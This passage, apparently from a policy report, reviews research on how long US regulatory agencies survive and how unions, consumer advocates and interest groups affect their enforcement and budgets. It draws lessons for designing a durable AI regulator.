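Lewis observed no agency for more than 52 years, so the 98-year figure should not be taken literally. The ten-year figures fall within the period he observed, but they describe only the legal survival of American agencies of the late twentieth century.

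### How firm the estimates are

Lewis uses one-tailed tests, which check only whether a feature lengthens an agency's life. A two-tailed test also allows for the possibility that the feature shortens it, so it requires stronger evidence. He says he chose one-tailed tests because his theory predicts the direction of each effect, and because the forms of insulation often occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate precisely. The effect of every form of insulation except fixed terms is also statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-tailed test.

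The evidence that fixed terms have an effect is weak. If they had none, chance would produce an estimate at least this far above zero about one time in ten, and one at least this far from zero in either direction about one time in five. When Lewis uses standard errors that allow for repeated observations of the same agency, the result is not significant even in a one-tailed test at the 10 per cent level.

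Fixed terms may give less protection than is often assumed. Lewis cites Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast's study of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between unions and employers. They found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the board through appointments. An AI commission whose members serve staggered five-year terms could also change direction within a single presidency if enough seats fell vacant early. Lewis's variable records whether officials had fixed terms, so it does not directly measure what an agency loses when a court removes for-cause protection.

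The weak result also matters for Lewis's theory that insulation works mainly by keeping an agency's policies close to what Congress wants. His evidence for the theory is the effects of fixed terms and party balance, and with fixed terms in doubt, it comes mostly from party balance. Only 23 agencies had party balance, and all but one of them were boards or commissions. When Lewis re-estimated the effects with a model that allows for changing political conditions, the effect of party balance was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level on a one-tailed test.

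The large effect of bypassing White House budget review comes from a mixed group of 39 agencies. Most were government corporations, such as Amtrak, or bodies that belonged to Congress or the courts, such as the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. Lewis names only seven agencies whose own statutes exempted them from the review, including the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board. A government corporation can differ from a regulator in its income, work and customers as well as its budget procedure. The fourfold increase in median life is therefore a poor guide to how much longer an AI regulator would last if Congress gave it the same exemption.

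Lewis also did not know when each agency gained its exemption, and some gained theirs after they were created. An agency that lasts thirty years has more chances to gain an exemption than one that lasts three, so survival may have led to some of the exemptions. He reports that most of them were in the original statutes, which limits the problem.

He found an even larger effect (a coefficient of 2.45) for agencies that Congress had excluded from presidents' reorganisation plans. But only one of those agencies, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, ended, so he warns that the estimate may be too high. Presidents' power to submit such plans lapsed after 1983, so the result has less bearing on how to design a new agency.

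The finding for agencies created by statute is firmer. It rests on many more cases, since Congress created 42 per cent of the agencies in the data. The effect also stays positive and statistically significant when Lewis adjusts for an agency's initial budget, drops temporary agencies or compares agencies created in the same year. His simulations suggest that statutory agencies are 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to last fifteen years than agencies created by executive action.

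Divided government at an agency's creation made almost no difference to how long the agency lasted, and the effects of insulation remained after adjusting for it. They also remained when Lewis adjusted for the size of the founding majority and how long it had held power. These checks make it less likely that insulated agencies last only because of the political conditions at their founding.

### What a change of government does

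Lewis finds that an agency's yearly risk of termination is about 67 per cent higher when the president belongs to a different party from the president in office at its creation. The risk is also about twice as high when one party controls both Congress and the presidency as when control is divided. A new majority in the House of Representatives matters little on its own. Lewis finds the largest increase, 236 per cent, when one party controlled the government at an agency's founding and the other party later controls all of it. An agency with a 4 per cent yearly risk would then face one of about 13 per cent.

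The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had made several enemies before Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. Its cotton price forecasts had annoyed members of Congress, and a community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives because of what it implied about race. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' organisation, had also consistently opposed the agency. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it and divided its work between two other agencies.

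Party also affects what politicians conclude from an agency's failure. When congressional investigators found improper influence over loans at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in the early 1950s, both parties agreed there was a problem, but Democrats proposed a single administrator and a rule that every loan must serve the public interest, while Republicans wanted to abolish the agency. If an AI regulator missed a serious accident, its supporters could likewise demand more inspectors and its opponents could demand that it be abolished.

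Insulation reduces the risk of termination, but elections still matter. In the 2004 analysis, which includes the insulating features, a change in the president's party still raises the risk by 65 per cent. The most direct test of insulation would be whether it helps more when an unfriendly government takes over. The closest test that Lewis reports is whether a statute protects agencies more under Republican presidents, who may be keener to shrink the government. The difference was not statistically significant, and the estimate was in the direction of less protection under Republicans.

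The US federal testing centre for AI survived a change in the president's party, from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025. This is some evidence that the centre is durable, though a new president can also find uses for an office that a predecessor created.

### The risk peak at about five years

Three accounts of agency survival differ on how an agency's yearly risk of being terminated changes with age. In Downs's account, the risk starts high and falls as the agency gains allies. If founders protect their agencies well but their coalition later breaks up, the risk should start low and rise. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, predict that the risk rises at first and then falls, because politicians need time to find out whether an agency is any good.

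Their model assumes that politicians learn mostly from rare and embarrassing events. An agency can fail at a task that everyone wanted it to complete, or defy the politicians who created it. Neither comes to light often, and one scandal does not reveal whether the agency is bad or merely unlucky. Terminating an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait for more evidence. They keep a running total of how much more trouble the agency has caused than an average agency would have caused by the same age:

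S(t) = Z(t) − λt.

Z(t) is the total harm an agency has caused politicians by the time it is t years old, and λ is the harm an average agency causes them in a year. Politicians end the agency when S first passes a threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of termination because waiting has some value when a decision is hard to undo.

Suppose an average agency causes 2 points of harm a year and the threshold is 15. The Model Inspection Office misses a dangerous AI model in its first year, which does politicians 10 points of harm. At the end of that year S is 10 − 2 = 8, so the Office survives. A second failure, in its fourth year, does 15 points of harm. S rises to 25 − 8 = 17, and the politicians close the Office. If the second failure had come in the seventh year instead, the three extra years without trouble would have lowered S to 25 − 14 = 11, and the Office would have survived.

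The risk that an agency is abolished starts near zero, because almost no agency can accumulate enough trouble to pass the threshold immediately. The risk rises as the worst agencies pass it, then falls because the survivors are mostly agencies that rarely cause trouble. The model leaves out bargaining between politicians and assumes that an agency cannot learn to make fewer mistakes.

Carpenter and Lewis tested the prediction on 398 agencies, using a version of the same data without temporary agencies. In the raw data, the risk of termination peaks at about five years. It rises again at 28 years, but that may be because so few agencies were that old. Two of their models put the peak between five and twelve years, and their conclusion gives twelve as the best estimate. In a third, more flexible model, the risks in years two and five are statistically indistinguishable, and the difference between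 years one and five is significant only at about the 10 per cent level. The evidence that risk is higher in the first several years than later is stronger than the evidence for any particular peak.

A late change of government could produce the same pattern, since an agency's founders often stay in power for its first few years. Carpenter and Lewis adjusted for changes in party control and still found that the risk rises and then falls. But they concede that another explanation would fit the data equally well. The risk might rise as an agency's founding coalition gradually dissolves, then fall as the agency wins new allies among organised groups.

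The two readings suggest different ways for an AI regulator to survive its first decade. If politicians are learning about its quality, avoiding an early disaster matters most. If its coalition is dissolving, the regulator needs supporters who will still be active after its founders leave office. The question is a practical one for the US testing centre, which will be five years old in November 2028, two months before the next presidential inauguration. However, the estimates come from larger agencies and cannot predict whether a single office will survive.

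Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies are less likely to be closed when the budget deficit is large, although politicians often justify closing agencies by saying it saves money. Closing an agency has immediate costs, such as severance pay and spending to win over opponents, and its duties usually pass to another agency that also needs money. They estimate that an agency's chance of lasting fifty years would be more than 15 percentage points higher under a permanently large deficit than under a surplus.

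Carpenter and Lewis deliberately did not count hollowing out as termination. They acknowledge that a budget cut can leave an agency effectively dead, but argue that this is rare and often comes shortly before formal termination. If they are right, the survival figures miss little, but the data don't include the yearly staff and budget records needed to check this.

### The missing measure of group support

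None of these studies measures how much organised support each agency had. Lewis writes in a footnote that the ideal control would be "the degree of clientele support". He had no measure of it, so he controlled instead for the type of work an agency does, recording whether it regulates, settles disputes or pays for itself through sales.

Lewis estimates that, other things equal, a regulatory agency has a 48 per cent chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 25 per cent for other agencies. One possible reason is that regulation creates groups with a strong interest in keeping it. But his measure gives every regulator the same value, whether it has the support of a million-member union or no supporters at all, so it cannot explain why one regulator outlasts another, which is what somebody designing an AI regulator needs to know.

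Leaving out group support can also distort the estimated effect of insulation. In a simplified version of Lewis's model,

estimated effect = true effect of insulation + (effect of support × difference in support),

where the difference is the share of insulated agencies that have strong support minus the share among other agencies. Suppose insulation truly adds 0.30 to the logarithm of an agency's life and strong support adds 0.80. If 70 per cent of insulated agencies have strong support but only 40 per cent of the others do, the estimate will be 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.54. Insulation will appear to lengthen an agency's life by 72 per cent when it really lengthens it by 35 per cent. If the two shares are the other way round, the estimate falls to 0.06 and insulation appears almost useless.

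The estimate for creation by statute is probably too high. Passing a law takes a larger coalition than issuing an executive order, so an agency created by statute is more likely to have had organised supporters from the start. If those supporters stayed active, they explain some of the longer life that Lewis credits to the statute. Moe's theory suggests a similar bias for other forms of insulation, since groups that care whether a policy lasts have a reason to demand legal protection for it.

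The direction of any bias is harder to guess for party-balanced boards. Founders can guarantee the other party a share of the seats to win its votes, so these boards may be most common where an agency has strong opponents. Founders may also rely on legal protection when they doubt that their supporters will stay organised. In either case, the estimate for party balance could be too low.

Adjusting for present-day support would not fully solve the problem. Carpenter and Lewis suggest that insulation may give an agency time to form ties with interest groups. If it does, support is partly a result of insulation, and adjusting for it would hide one of the ways insulation works. A better study would measure support when each agency was founded, before insulation could have affected it, and track later changes separately.

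Carpenter and Lewis unexpectedly found that terminations increase with unemployment, with each extra percentage point raising the risk by roughly a fifth. They suggest that unemployment may weaken unions' bargaining power, which is the closest they come to evidence about organised groups. This is speculation after the fact, since they did not measure union strength. Unemployment could instead increase the pressure to cut spending, which is why Lewis included it in his 2002 analysis, but that explanation fits poorly with the finding that deficits protect agencies.

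Better data on groups might show that they don't always protect agencies. Carpenter and Lewis note that politicians would probably learn more about an agency's failures if it had a well-organised constituency. In their model, this added information could bring a bad agency closer to termination. A watchdog that reported every missed inspection at an AI regulator might get the problems fixed, but it could also give the regulator's opponents a reason to close it.

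The main obstacle to a better study is the work of tracking group support over time, which Carpenter and Lewis point out could require a separate observation for each of more than 6,500 agency-years. Researchers could reduce the task by measuring support only at an agency's founding and whenever a new party takes the White House, which happened six times between 1946 and 1997. They could count the groups that testified, submitted comments or went to court on the agency's behalf. They would also need to count unions and consumer groups separately from regulated firms, because an agency's clientele can include both. Otherwise, an AI regulator that survived because developers liked it would count as evidence that civil society protects oversight.

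## What unions, consumer advocates and watchdogs change inside a regulatory system

Lewis's data on agency survival don't cover organised support, but other researchers have studied how organised groups affect an agency's everyday work. They compared workplaces with and without unions, states with and without consumer advocates, and farm bureaus with many and few supporters. They measured inspections, injuries, electricity prices and budgets, but not agency survival.

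### How unions change inspections

People who work somewhere all year can learn more about its hazards than an inspector who visits for a few hours or days. Sojourner and Yang, in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement*, describe how unions can bring that knowledge to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law. Unions teach workers their legal rights and press for enforcement when an employer violates them. Unionised workers may also be more likely to report hazards, request inspections and take part in them, in person or through a representative.

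Weil (1991), in *Enforcing OSHA*, was one of the first to study these effects. According to a summary on a federal research site, he found that unionised workplaces were more likely to receive safety inspections and to enforce OSHA's standards. His earlier work on coal mines, summarised in *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013), found that in the early 1980s federal inspectors visited union mines more often than non-union mines and stayed longer. They also issued more citations per inspection and allowed less time to fix each violation. Union mines paid higher penalties per violation and had less success in reducing them on appeal. Morantz found that some of these gaps, including those in inspection hours and proposed fines for serious violations, persisted in data from 1995 to 2009.

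Comparisons like these cannot easily separate a union's influence from other differences between workplaces. In the research review *What Unions Do for Regulation*, Morantz (2017) points out that most unionised workplaces are large, so an apparent effect of unions may be an effect of size. Workers may also unionise because their managers ignore them, and those managers might attract more inspections even without a union.

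A 1991 Oregon law requiring workplaces to have health and safety committees allowed a better comparison. Weil (1999), in *Are mandated health and safety committees substitutes*, compared inspection records from the two years before the change with those from the two years after. Enforcement strengthened considerably in union workplaces and only slightly in the others, so the gap between them widened. It should have narrowed if committees could do a union's job. The result comes from one state over four years, but it suggests that a legal right to take part helps people more when they already have an organisation supporting them. A law requiring every AI developer to set up a staff safety committee might therefore do little where the staff have no union.

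More enforcement in union workplaces does not necessarily mean more enforcement overall. Suppose an agency has 1,000 inspection hours a year, and union requests move 200 of them from small non-union firms to large union plants. Weil's comparison would show a strong union effect, even though the agency's total hours had not changed.

The agency might even prevent fewer injuries. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) report that, in their earlier study of manufacturing from 1992 to 1998, inspections that led to penalties had no preventive effect at workplaces with more than 250 workers but reduced injuries at smaller ones, especially non-union workplaces with fewer than 100 workers.

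### Fewer deaths but more reported injuries

Most studies of American coal mines in the 1970s and 1980s found either no safety benefit from unions or more reported injuries in union mines. Morantz re-examined the question using data on 2,645 underground mines from 1993 to 2010. She compared injuries per hour worked in union and non-union mines, adjusting for differences such as size, age, productivity and past violations. The table shows the results of her main model.

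| Type of injury | Rate in union mines compared with non-union mines | How easily it can go unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% lower | Hardly ever |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations (including deaths) | 24% lower | With difficulty |
| All injuries | 15% higher | More easily |
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as repetitive strain | 35% higher | Most easily |

One would expect this pattern if union mines were safer but their miners reported a larger share of their injuries. Non-union miners may leave injuries unreported because they fear reprisals, and union and non-union mines may differ in which minor injuries they count. Some unions may also encourage exaggerated claims.

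Suppose a union mine has 20 serious and 60 minor injuries in a year, while a non-union mine of the same size has 25 serious and 80 minor ones. Miners at both report every serious injury, but union miners report 90 per cent of the minor ones and non-union miners only half. The union mine records 74 injuries and the non-union mine 65, so the safer mine looks more dangerous. Counts of AI incidents could mislead in the same way, because a developer whose staff can report problems without risking their jobs may record more incidents than a more careless competitor.

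Morantz's estimates are imprecise, especially for deaths. Her 95 per cent ranges are 14 to 32 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent fewer deaths. Only 353 miners died in the mines she studied, 75 of them in union mines. She also lacked data on miners' ages, experience and pay at each mine. Most researchers believe that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make unions look less effective than they are. The opposite bias is possible if operators who neglect safety are also the best at defeating unions, though Morantz knew of no research confirming this.

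One way to deal with such hidden differences is to compare the same mine before and after it gains or loses a union. Morantz could do this for 164 mines. Deaths were about 62 per cent lower under a union, but the difference in traumatic injuries was too small to distinguish from chance. She gives these results little weight because only 6 per cent of mines changed status, and more than half of those had a major disruption, such as a new operator or a collapse in production, at around the same time. Other researchers cannot easily check her work because the government agency that supplied the union data does not allow her to share it.

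If unions do make mines safer, extra government inspections are probably not the main reason. The gap in enforcement between union and non-union mines shrinks as mines get larger, but the safety gap is widest in the largest mines, where unionisation was associated with 30 per cent fewer traumatic injuries. In the smallest mines, there was no clear difference in injuries.

The miners' own activities are a more likely explanation. The United Mine Workers of America has safety committees at individual mines that inspect the site and train miners. Under the union's contract with an association of coal operators, a committee can in extreme cases shut down a hazardous section of a mine. Some protection could therefore remain after a hostile government had severely weakened the inspectorate. Morantz measured injuries but did not test what happens when inspectors disappear.

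The miners' union also seems to have taken a long time to become effective. It demanded better safety in its first constitution, in 1890, and helped secure the 1969 law that expanded federal mine inspection. Yet Morantz found no clear difference in traumatic injury rates between union and non-union mines from 1993 to 1998. From 1999 onwards, the rate was more than 30 per cent lower in union mines.

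Her preferred explanation is that the union had to train members to use their new legal and contractual rights, which it began to do more systematically in the 1980s. Even a long-established union or consumer association could therefore need years to learn how to use a new AI law. The organisation may also be weaker by then. The share of active mines with a union, for example, fell from 18.4 per cent in 1993 to 8.9 per cent in 2010.

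### Paying for an expert on the other side

US state commissions decide what monopoly electricity companies may charge. A company that wants higher prices usually asks for a rate review, a formal hearing where it presents its costs and proposes a return for its shareholders. Before the 1970s, a consumer group had to persuade the commission to let it take part, and households rarely had enough at stake to pay for lawyers and economists.

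Most states have since created consumer advocates, public offices with a legal right to take part in these hearings, see the company's evidence and appeal to the courts. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) counts 33 states with an advocate established by statute. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of one to two million dollars.

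Such an office belongs to the state, not to civil society. In 22 of the 33 states, the governor or attorney general appoints its head. Other advocates are closer to civil society, such as the non-profits described in NCEP's *Consumer Advocates Mini Guide* (2022), which may receive membership dues, donations, state money or compensation for taking part in hearings. By the guide's broader count, only five states have no advocate of any kind.

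A hearing over an Illinois utility, Commonwealth Edison, shows what an advocate can contribute. In 2006 the company wanted to raise its annual rates by 337 million dollars and earn an 11 per cent return on its shareholders' investment. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer advocate, hired an independent expert, who used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The state commission praised the Board's approach and set the return at 10.045 per cent, below the 10.19 per cent its own staff had recommended.

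Such evidence influences commissioners partly because they must justify their decisions, and a court may overturn a decision if they ignore a credible argument. An advocate in hearings on AI models would similarly need access to the developer's test results, money for its own experts and a right to appeal. A right to submit comments alone would give it much less influence.

Fremeth and colleagues studied all 1,349 major rate reviews of electricity companies across the country between 1980 and 2007. They estimate that a consumer advocate lowers the return a commission allows by 0.45 percentage points. For an average company with 1.75 billion dollars of shareholders' equity, that is about 7.9 million dollars a year (0.0045 × 1.75 billion), or 3.7 per cent of operating income. If the company passed the whole saving on to its customers in equal proportion, a household would save about six dollars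 a year. Few households would organise to save that amount, which is why paying somebody to represent them can make a difference.

A simple comparison would understate the effect because companies choose when to ask for a review. A company that expects opposition may wait until it has a strong case, so the reviews in states with advocates would be unusually favourable to companies. Fremeth and colleagues found that companies in states with an advocate were 14 percentage points less likely to go through a review in a given year. Adjusting for this selection raised their estimate of the advocate's effect from 0.33 to 0.45 points.

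They also compared each state with itself over time, which removes the influence of lasting differences between states. But a state's politics may have become more favourable to consumers just as it created an advocate. To address this, they used the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have an advocate. The estimated effect grew to 0.83 points. This method works only if whatever leads a state to have an ombudsman does not affect electricity prices except through the advocate. That is doubtful, because Fremeth and colleagues chose the ombudsman as a possible sign that a state generally favours consumers, and such a state might also appoint tougher commissioners.

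Advocates may do more to shift costs between customers than to restrain companies. In states with an advocate, households paid less relative to businesses, a difference worth about 42 dollars a year to the average household. This estimate depends on only three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007, so it is less reliable than the result for company returns. Still, the estimate suggests that a public advocate for AI users could help them without making developers behave any better.

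The same data offer weak evidence about environmental groups. Where membership of the Sierra Club, a large American environmental group, was well above average, companies had fewer rate reviews and commissions allowed returns about 0.37 points lower. But membership was only a background variable in the analysis and may reflect a state's wider politics. The result is also not evidence of whether local campaigners or their lawsuits make polluters obey the law.

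### Creating a defender before losing office

The politicians who created these advocates often had reason to worry about the next election. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) estimates the chance that each of 46 states would create an advocate in a given year from 1970 to 1995. It scores a government's security by multiplying the share of recent years in which the governor's party had held that office by the current majority's average share of legislative seats. If the governor's party had been in office for two of the past ten years and the majority had averaged 55 per cent of the seats, the score would be 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.11.

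Holburn and Vanden Bergh estimate that an otherwise average state under full Democratic control had a 20 per cent chance of creating an advocate in a given year if its security score was zero, and a less than 1 per cent chance if the score was one. The effect was especially strong for advocates who represented households but not industrial customers. Holburn and Vanden Bergh detected none for advocates who represented every kind of customer. Industry was already well organised, so politicians who wanted to protect it had less need to give it a publicly funded representative.

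These findings fit Moe's theory that a coalition protects its policies when it expects to lose power. They also partly answer Lewis's objection that the next government can repeal whatever its predecessor enacted. An advocate has its own staff and a reason to oppose repeal, so creating one adds an organised defender as well as a legal obstacle.

But the study has only 31 cases of adoption, and its models contain more than a dozen variables plus adjustments for year and region. It also uses past election results to infer what politicians expected, without direct evidence of their motives.

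State consumer advocates seem to have lasted so far. Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had dismantled its advocate, and several had strengthened theirs. If the 33 offices had faced the 3.9 per cent yearly risk of termination in Lewis's federal data, about 21 would have ended by 2007. The comparison is rough because state offices may face different risks from federal agencies.

The researchers may also have missed some closures, since they drew their list from state websites and the advocates' national association, where an abolished office might not appear. Kentucky and Oregon are on Holburn and Vanden Bergh's list but not on the later one, most likely because the definition changed. Still, the discrepancy shows how easily an office can drop out of such a record. Neither study tracks the advocates' staff and budgets over time, so both could have missed offices that stayed open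 but lost staff or funding.

### Defending an agency's budget

Budget evidence bears more directly on hollowing out. In *Bureaus, Clients, and Congress*, Meier and Van Lohuizen (1978) studied 20 US Department of Agriculture bureaus over fiscal years 1971 to 1976. They counted the groups that testified about each bureau before the congressional subcommittees that set its budget, which ranged from none for the National Agricultural Library to 216 for the Agricultural Research Service. They also looked at how fast each bureau's budget grew and how much of its request Congress granted.

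Bureaus with more groups testifying did better on both measures. The number of members of Congress who testified was even more strongly related to how much of its request a bureau received. One reason may be that legislators who hear nothing about a programme assume that nobody will miss it, as the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had argued.

The strength of a group's commitment did not seem to matter. Meier and Van Lohuizen scored the testimony, rating witnesses who supported a whole bureau higher than those who supported only one of its programmes. Bureaus with higher average scores did no better. They acknowledge that the measure was crude. Groups also spoke favourably 81 per cent of the time on average, so there was little disagreement to measure. Still, the result suggests that an AI regulator might gain more at a budget hearing from thirty organisations with some interest in its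 work than from three devoted ones.

The study does not establish that testimony increased budgets. Meier and Van Lohuizen split the bureaus at the median on each measure and did not adjust for a bureau's size or popularity. A growing budget can also attract witnesses, because it gives more people something to defend. Within single years, the correlation between group support and budget growth ranged from −0.07 to 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Meier and Van Lohuizen argue that events such as the Soviet grain purchases of the 1970s distorted individual budgets and that support raises budgets only over several years. That is plausible, but the study's six years are a short period in which to test it.

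Farm bureaus also differ from AI regulators in that most hand out benefits that Congress can divide among many recipients, so few people have a reason to testify against them. The same subcommittees briefly oversaw the Environmental Protection Agency, the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but Meier and Van Lohuizen left these agencies out because the agencies' work was so different. At a hearing on an AI regulator's budget, developers could testify for cuts while the regulator's allies testified against the cuts.

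### Why better enforcement may not keep an agency alive

OSHA's history shows that unions can help enforce a law while the agency responsible for it does less. According to Public Citizen's *Report Detailing OSHA Enforcement Actions from 1972 Through 1998*, inspections peaked in 1975 and then declined steadily. In every year of Bill Clinton's presidency that the report covers, OSHA carried out fewer inspections than in any year under his predecessors since the law took effect. Weil's findings date from the middle of this decline, so unionised workplaces were getting more attention from an agency that was inspecting less.

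Fewer inspections are a warning sign of hollowing out, but not proof of it. An agency may inspect less often because each inspection takes longer, and OSHA's penalties rose from 1987 to a peak of $121 million in 1991. Public Citizen is itself a watchdog, and its report is fire-alarm oversight of the agency's effort rather than of a particular employer's violations. The figures do not show whether earlier enforcement had provoked the decline.

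Firms have little reason to attack a regulator unless it imposes costs on them. If a consumer advocate costs an average electricity company $7.9 million a year, the company could gain more from abolishing the office than the state spends on running it. The advocates appear to have survived, which suggests that this motive is often not enough, perhaps because a politician who abolished one would have to explain the decision to voters who pay electricity bills. An AI regulator might have less protection, since most people would not see its benefits on a monthly bill.

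The best evidence in this research that unions can prevent repeal concerns labour law. According to Morantz's 2017 review, the economists Richard Freeman and James Medoff concluded that American unions usually failed when they sought laws to increase their own power. They also concluded that unions had more success helping to pass social reforms that benefited all workers, and that they stopped business interests from dismantling existing labour protections. These conclusions are judgements about political history and do not measure the unions' effect.

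The review also describes how unions can weaken themselves by winning protections for every worker. People then have less reason to join a union, so the law may lose some of its defenders. One study in the review found that labour was more likely to favour stronger environmental protection when union jobs were not at risk. Unions might likewise defend an AI regulator that protected their members from unsafe systems at work, but oppose it if its decisions threatened to close the data centres where other members worked.

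## Regulators with and without organised backers, from food and drugs to technology assessment

For a few agencies, historians can find out who supported each one and whether the support made a difference, which Lewis could not do for hundreds. The six American cases below vary in how well organised an agency's likely supporters were before it existed, and in how much the law protected it from politicians. Some of the agencies have lasted, Congress abolished others, and one was never created.

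Six chosen cases cannot show how often either kind of protection works. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of Lewis's research, mentions the Office of Technology Assessment among the agencies that had ended by 1997. Other cases from his list might suggest different lessons. But a single case can refute the claim that insulation always saves an agency, and a detailed history can show how a protection failed.

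### A food and drug regulator without a protected head

*Is It Time for Another Round of Consumer Protection?* (Cohen, 2010) describes three waves of the American consumer movement in the twentieth century. Campaigners in the first wave argued for the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The second wave, during the New Deal of the 1930s, brought further regulation of food and drugs, and the third came in the 1960s and 1970s.

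Many of the campaigners in each wave were women who already belonged to an organisation, such as the General Federation of Women's Clubs or, during the Depression, a local housewives' league. They boycotted goods they thought unsafe and lobbied for stricter laws. A women's club already had members and a meeting place when it began to campaign about bad food, which fits the theory that groups formed for other reasons have a head start.

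The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces these laws, has little insulation. It is part of a cabinet department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at any time. It has changed its name and its parent department since 1906 but kept its functions, so under Lewis's rule it has survived for more than a century. An agency can therefore last this long without for-cause protection or a party-balanced board.

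It is harder to show that organised groups kept the FDA alive. Cohen's waves came about two decades apart, and the agency survived the quieter years between them. Drug companies may have wanted it to continue, because doctors are more willing to prescribe a medicine that a trusted regulator has approved. Disasters could also have renewed support for the agency. Cohen counts a congressional investigation of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, among the origins of the third wave.

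The FDA's long life does not mean that it has always been strong. In 2009 Cohen described the agency as weakened and noted that the new Obama administration had committed to strengthening it.

### Unions that came late to workplace safety

In 1969, 43,000 coal miners shut down West Virginia's mines for three weeks to demand compensation for black lung disease. According to *Liberalism at Work* (Noble, 1986), a history of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the threat of a wider miners' movement forced Congress to act and helped to pass that year's mine safety law. The United Mine Workers initially opposed the miners' campaign, although it had long called for better safety.

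The 1970 law that created OSHA has a similar history. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, did not make workplace safety its first priority until that year, when a bill was certain to pass. Before then, a few union employees did most of the work. George Taylor, an economist at the federation, worked through government task forces. Anthony Mazzocchi of the oil and chemical workers' union publicised the issue among workers, and John Sheehan of the Steelworkers lobbied Congress.

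The Steelworkers' president, I. W. Abel, needed an issue that would win back the members after a little-known staff lawyer won more than 40 per cent of the vote against him in 1968. He sent busloads of workers to Washington to lobby for the bill. *The Origins of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970* also traces the law to protests by ordinary workers, who were angry with union officials as well as employers.

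In both cases the unions existed long before the law, but their leaders acted only under pressure from members or staff. A union's age is therefore a poor guide to what it will do about AI. A better sign would be whether its members already complain about AI or someone on its staff works on the issue full time.

Congress gave OSHA little political insulation, leaving it inside the Labor Department under a head whom the president can dismiss. Noble argues that this guaranteed intense partisan conflict over the agency's work. WTOP News' *OSHA has 6 inspectors to keep 60,000 West Virginia workplaces safe* (2026) explains that federal law requires several inspections of every coal mine each year, while most other workplaces can go years without one. Cutting mine inspections may therefore break the law, but OSHA can legally cut most of its visits.

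The most serious early threat to OSHA in Congress came in 1980 from S. 2153, a bill that would have exempted about 90 per cent of workplaces from the agency's inspections. Noble credits local safety groups, which coordinated their efforts, with helping to defeat it. There were about 20 of these groups at the time, made up of union branches, health professionals and activists.

These groups are also a good example of reverse causation, because OSHA helped to fund its own defenders. Nearly half of them had received grants from the agency, under a programme that spent three to four million dollars a year on safety education. Only a dozen or so survived intact into the 1980s, and Noble blames a lack of union support for the movement's decline.

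National unions defended OSHA too, but Noble calls their defence "unimaginative, uninspired, poorly funded, and often ineffectual". A group of high-hazard unions doubled their professional safety staff between 1976 and 1983, yet only six reported spending more than a dollar a year per worker on health and safety. Union membership fell from 25 per cent of the labour force in 1969 to 18 per cent in 1982.

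Since then OSHA has kept its mandate, but its resources have fallen behind its responsibilities. The AFL-CIO reports each year how long federal inspectors would take to visit every workplace once. According to ASSP, an association of safety professionals, the figure was 84 years when the first report came out. Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* puts the 2026 figure at 191 years.

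Much of that change would have happened without any cuts to the agency. The 2026 report, quoted by Common Dreams, says that OSHA now covers 85 per cent more establishments than it did 35 years ago, on a budget that Congress has reduced by 10 per cent. If OSHA had kept making the same number of inspections, growth in the number of workplaces alone would have lengthened the interval to about 155 years (84 × 1.85).

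Enforcement has also fallen under the second Trump administration. Jones Walker's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm* summarises a letter from Democratic senators citing OSHA's statistics. Between April and September 2025 the agency made 20 per cent fewer inspections than in the same months of 2024 and found 42 per cent fewer wilful violations. OSHA's head, David Keeling, replied that the agency had lost more than 180 inspectors in a year and aimed to fill 180 vacancies. The agency's leaders say they want a more balanced approach that combines enforcement with help for businesses.

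Mine safety has also suffered, despite its stricter statute. The AFL-CIO says the administration stopped the extra "impact" inspections of mines with a poor record (LaborPress, *AFL-CIO’s 2026 ‘Death On The Job Report*, 2026). A law that sets a minimum number of routine inspections does not necessarily protect targeted ones. *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reports that the mine inspectorate still had not closed recommendations dating from 2017.

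Congress has so far rejected two proposals to end worker safety training grants, according to the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation. Officials also reversed layoffs at the institute that studies workplace hazards, after a proposal to eliminate more than 90 per cent of its workforce. Unions objected to these cuts, but their objections may not have decided the outcome. The AFL-CIO has publicised OSHA's condition for 35 years and has not been able to reverse the agency's long decline.

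### Business organises in response

The laws of the late 1960s and early 1970s gave companies a reason to organise. According to Noble, employers had fought the OSHA bill badly, and many executives concluded they needed a new approach to politics. In 1972 the leaders of the largest corporations founded the Business Roundtable. The US Chamber of Commerce organised a Stop OSHA campaign and in 1977 opened a centre to fight regulation in court. Forty firms contributed a million dollars to a new council formed to oppose a single OSHA proposal on carcinogens.

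Companies also copied their opponents' methods. The National Legal Center for the Public Interest, which received money from the car, steel and oil industries, modelled its lawsuits on those of public-interest groups. Its Denver affiliate helped bring the case in which the Supreme Court limited OSHA's right to inspect firms without a warrant. The ruling left the agency in place but made its work harder.

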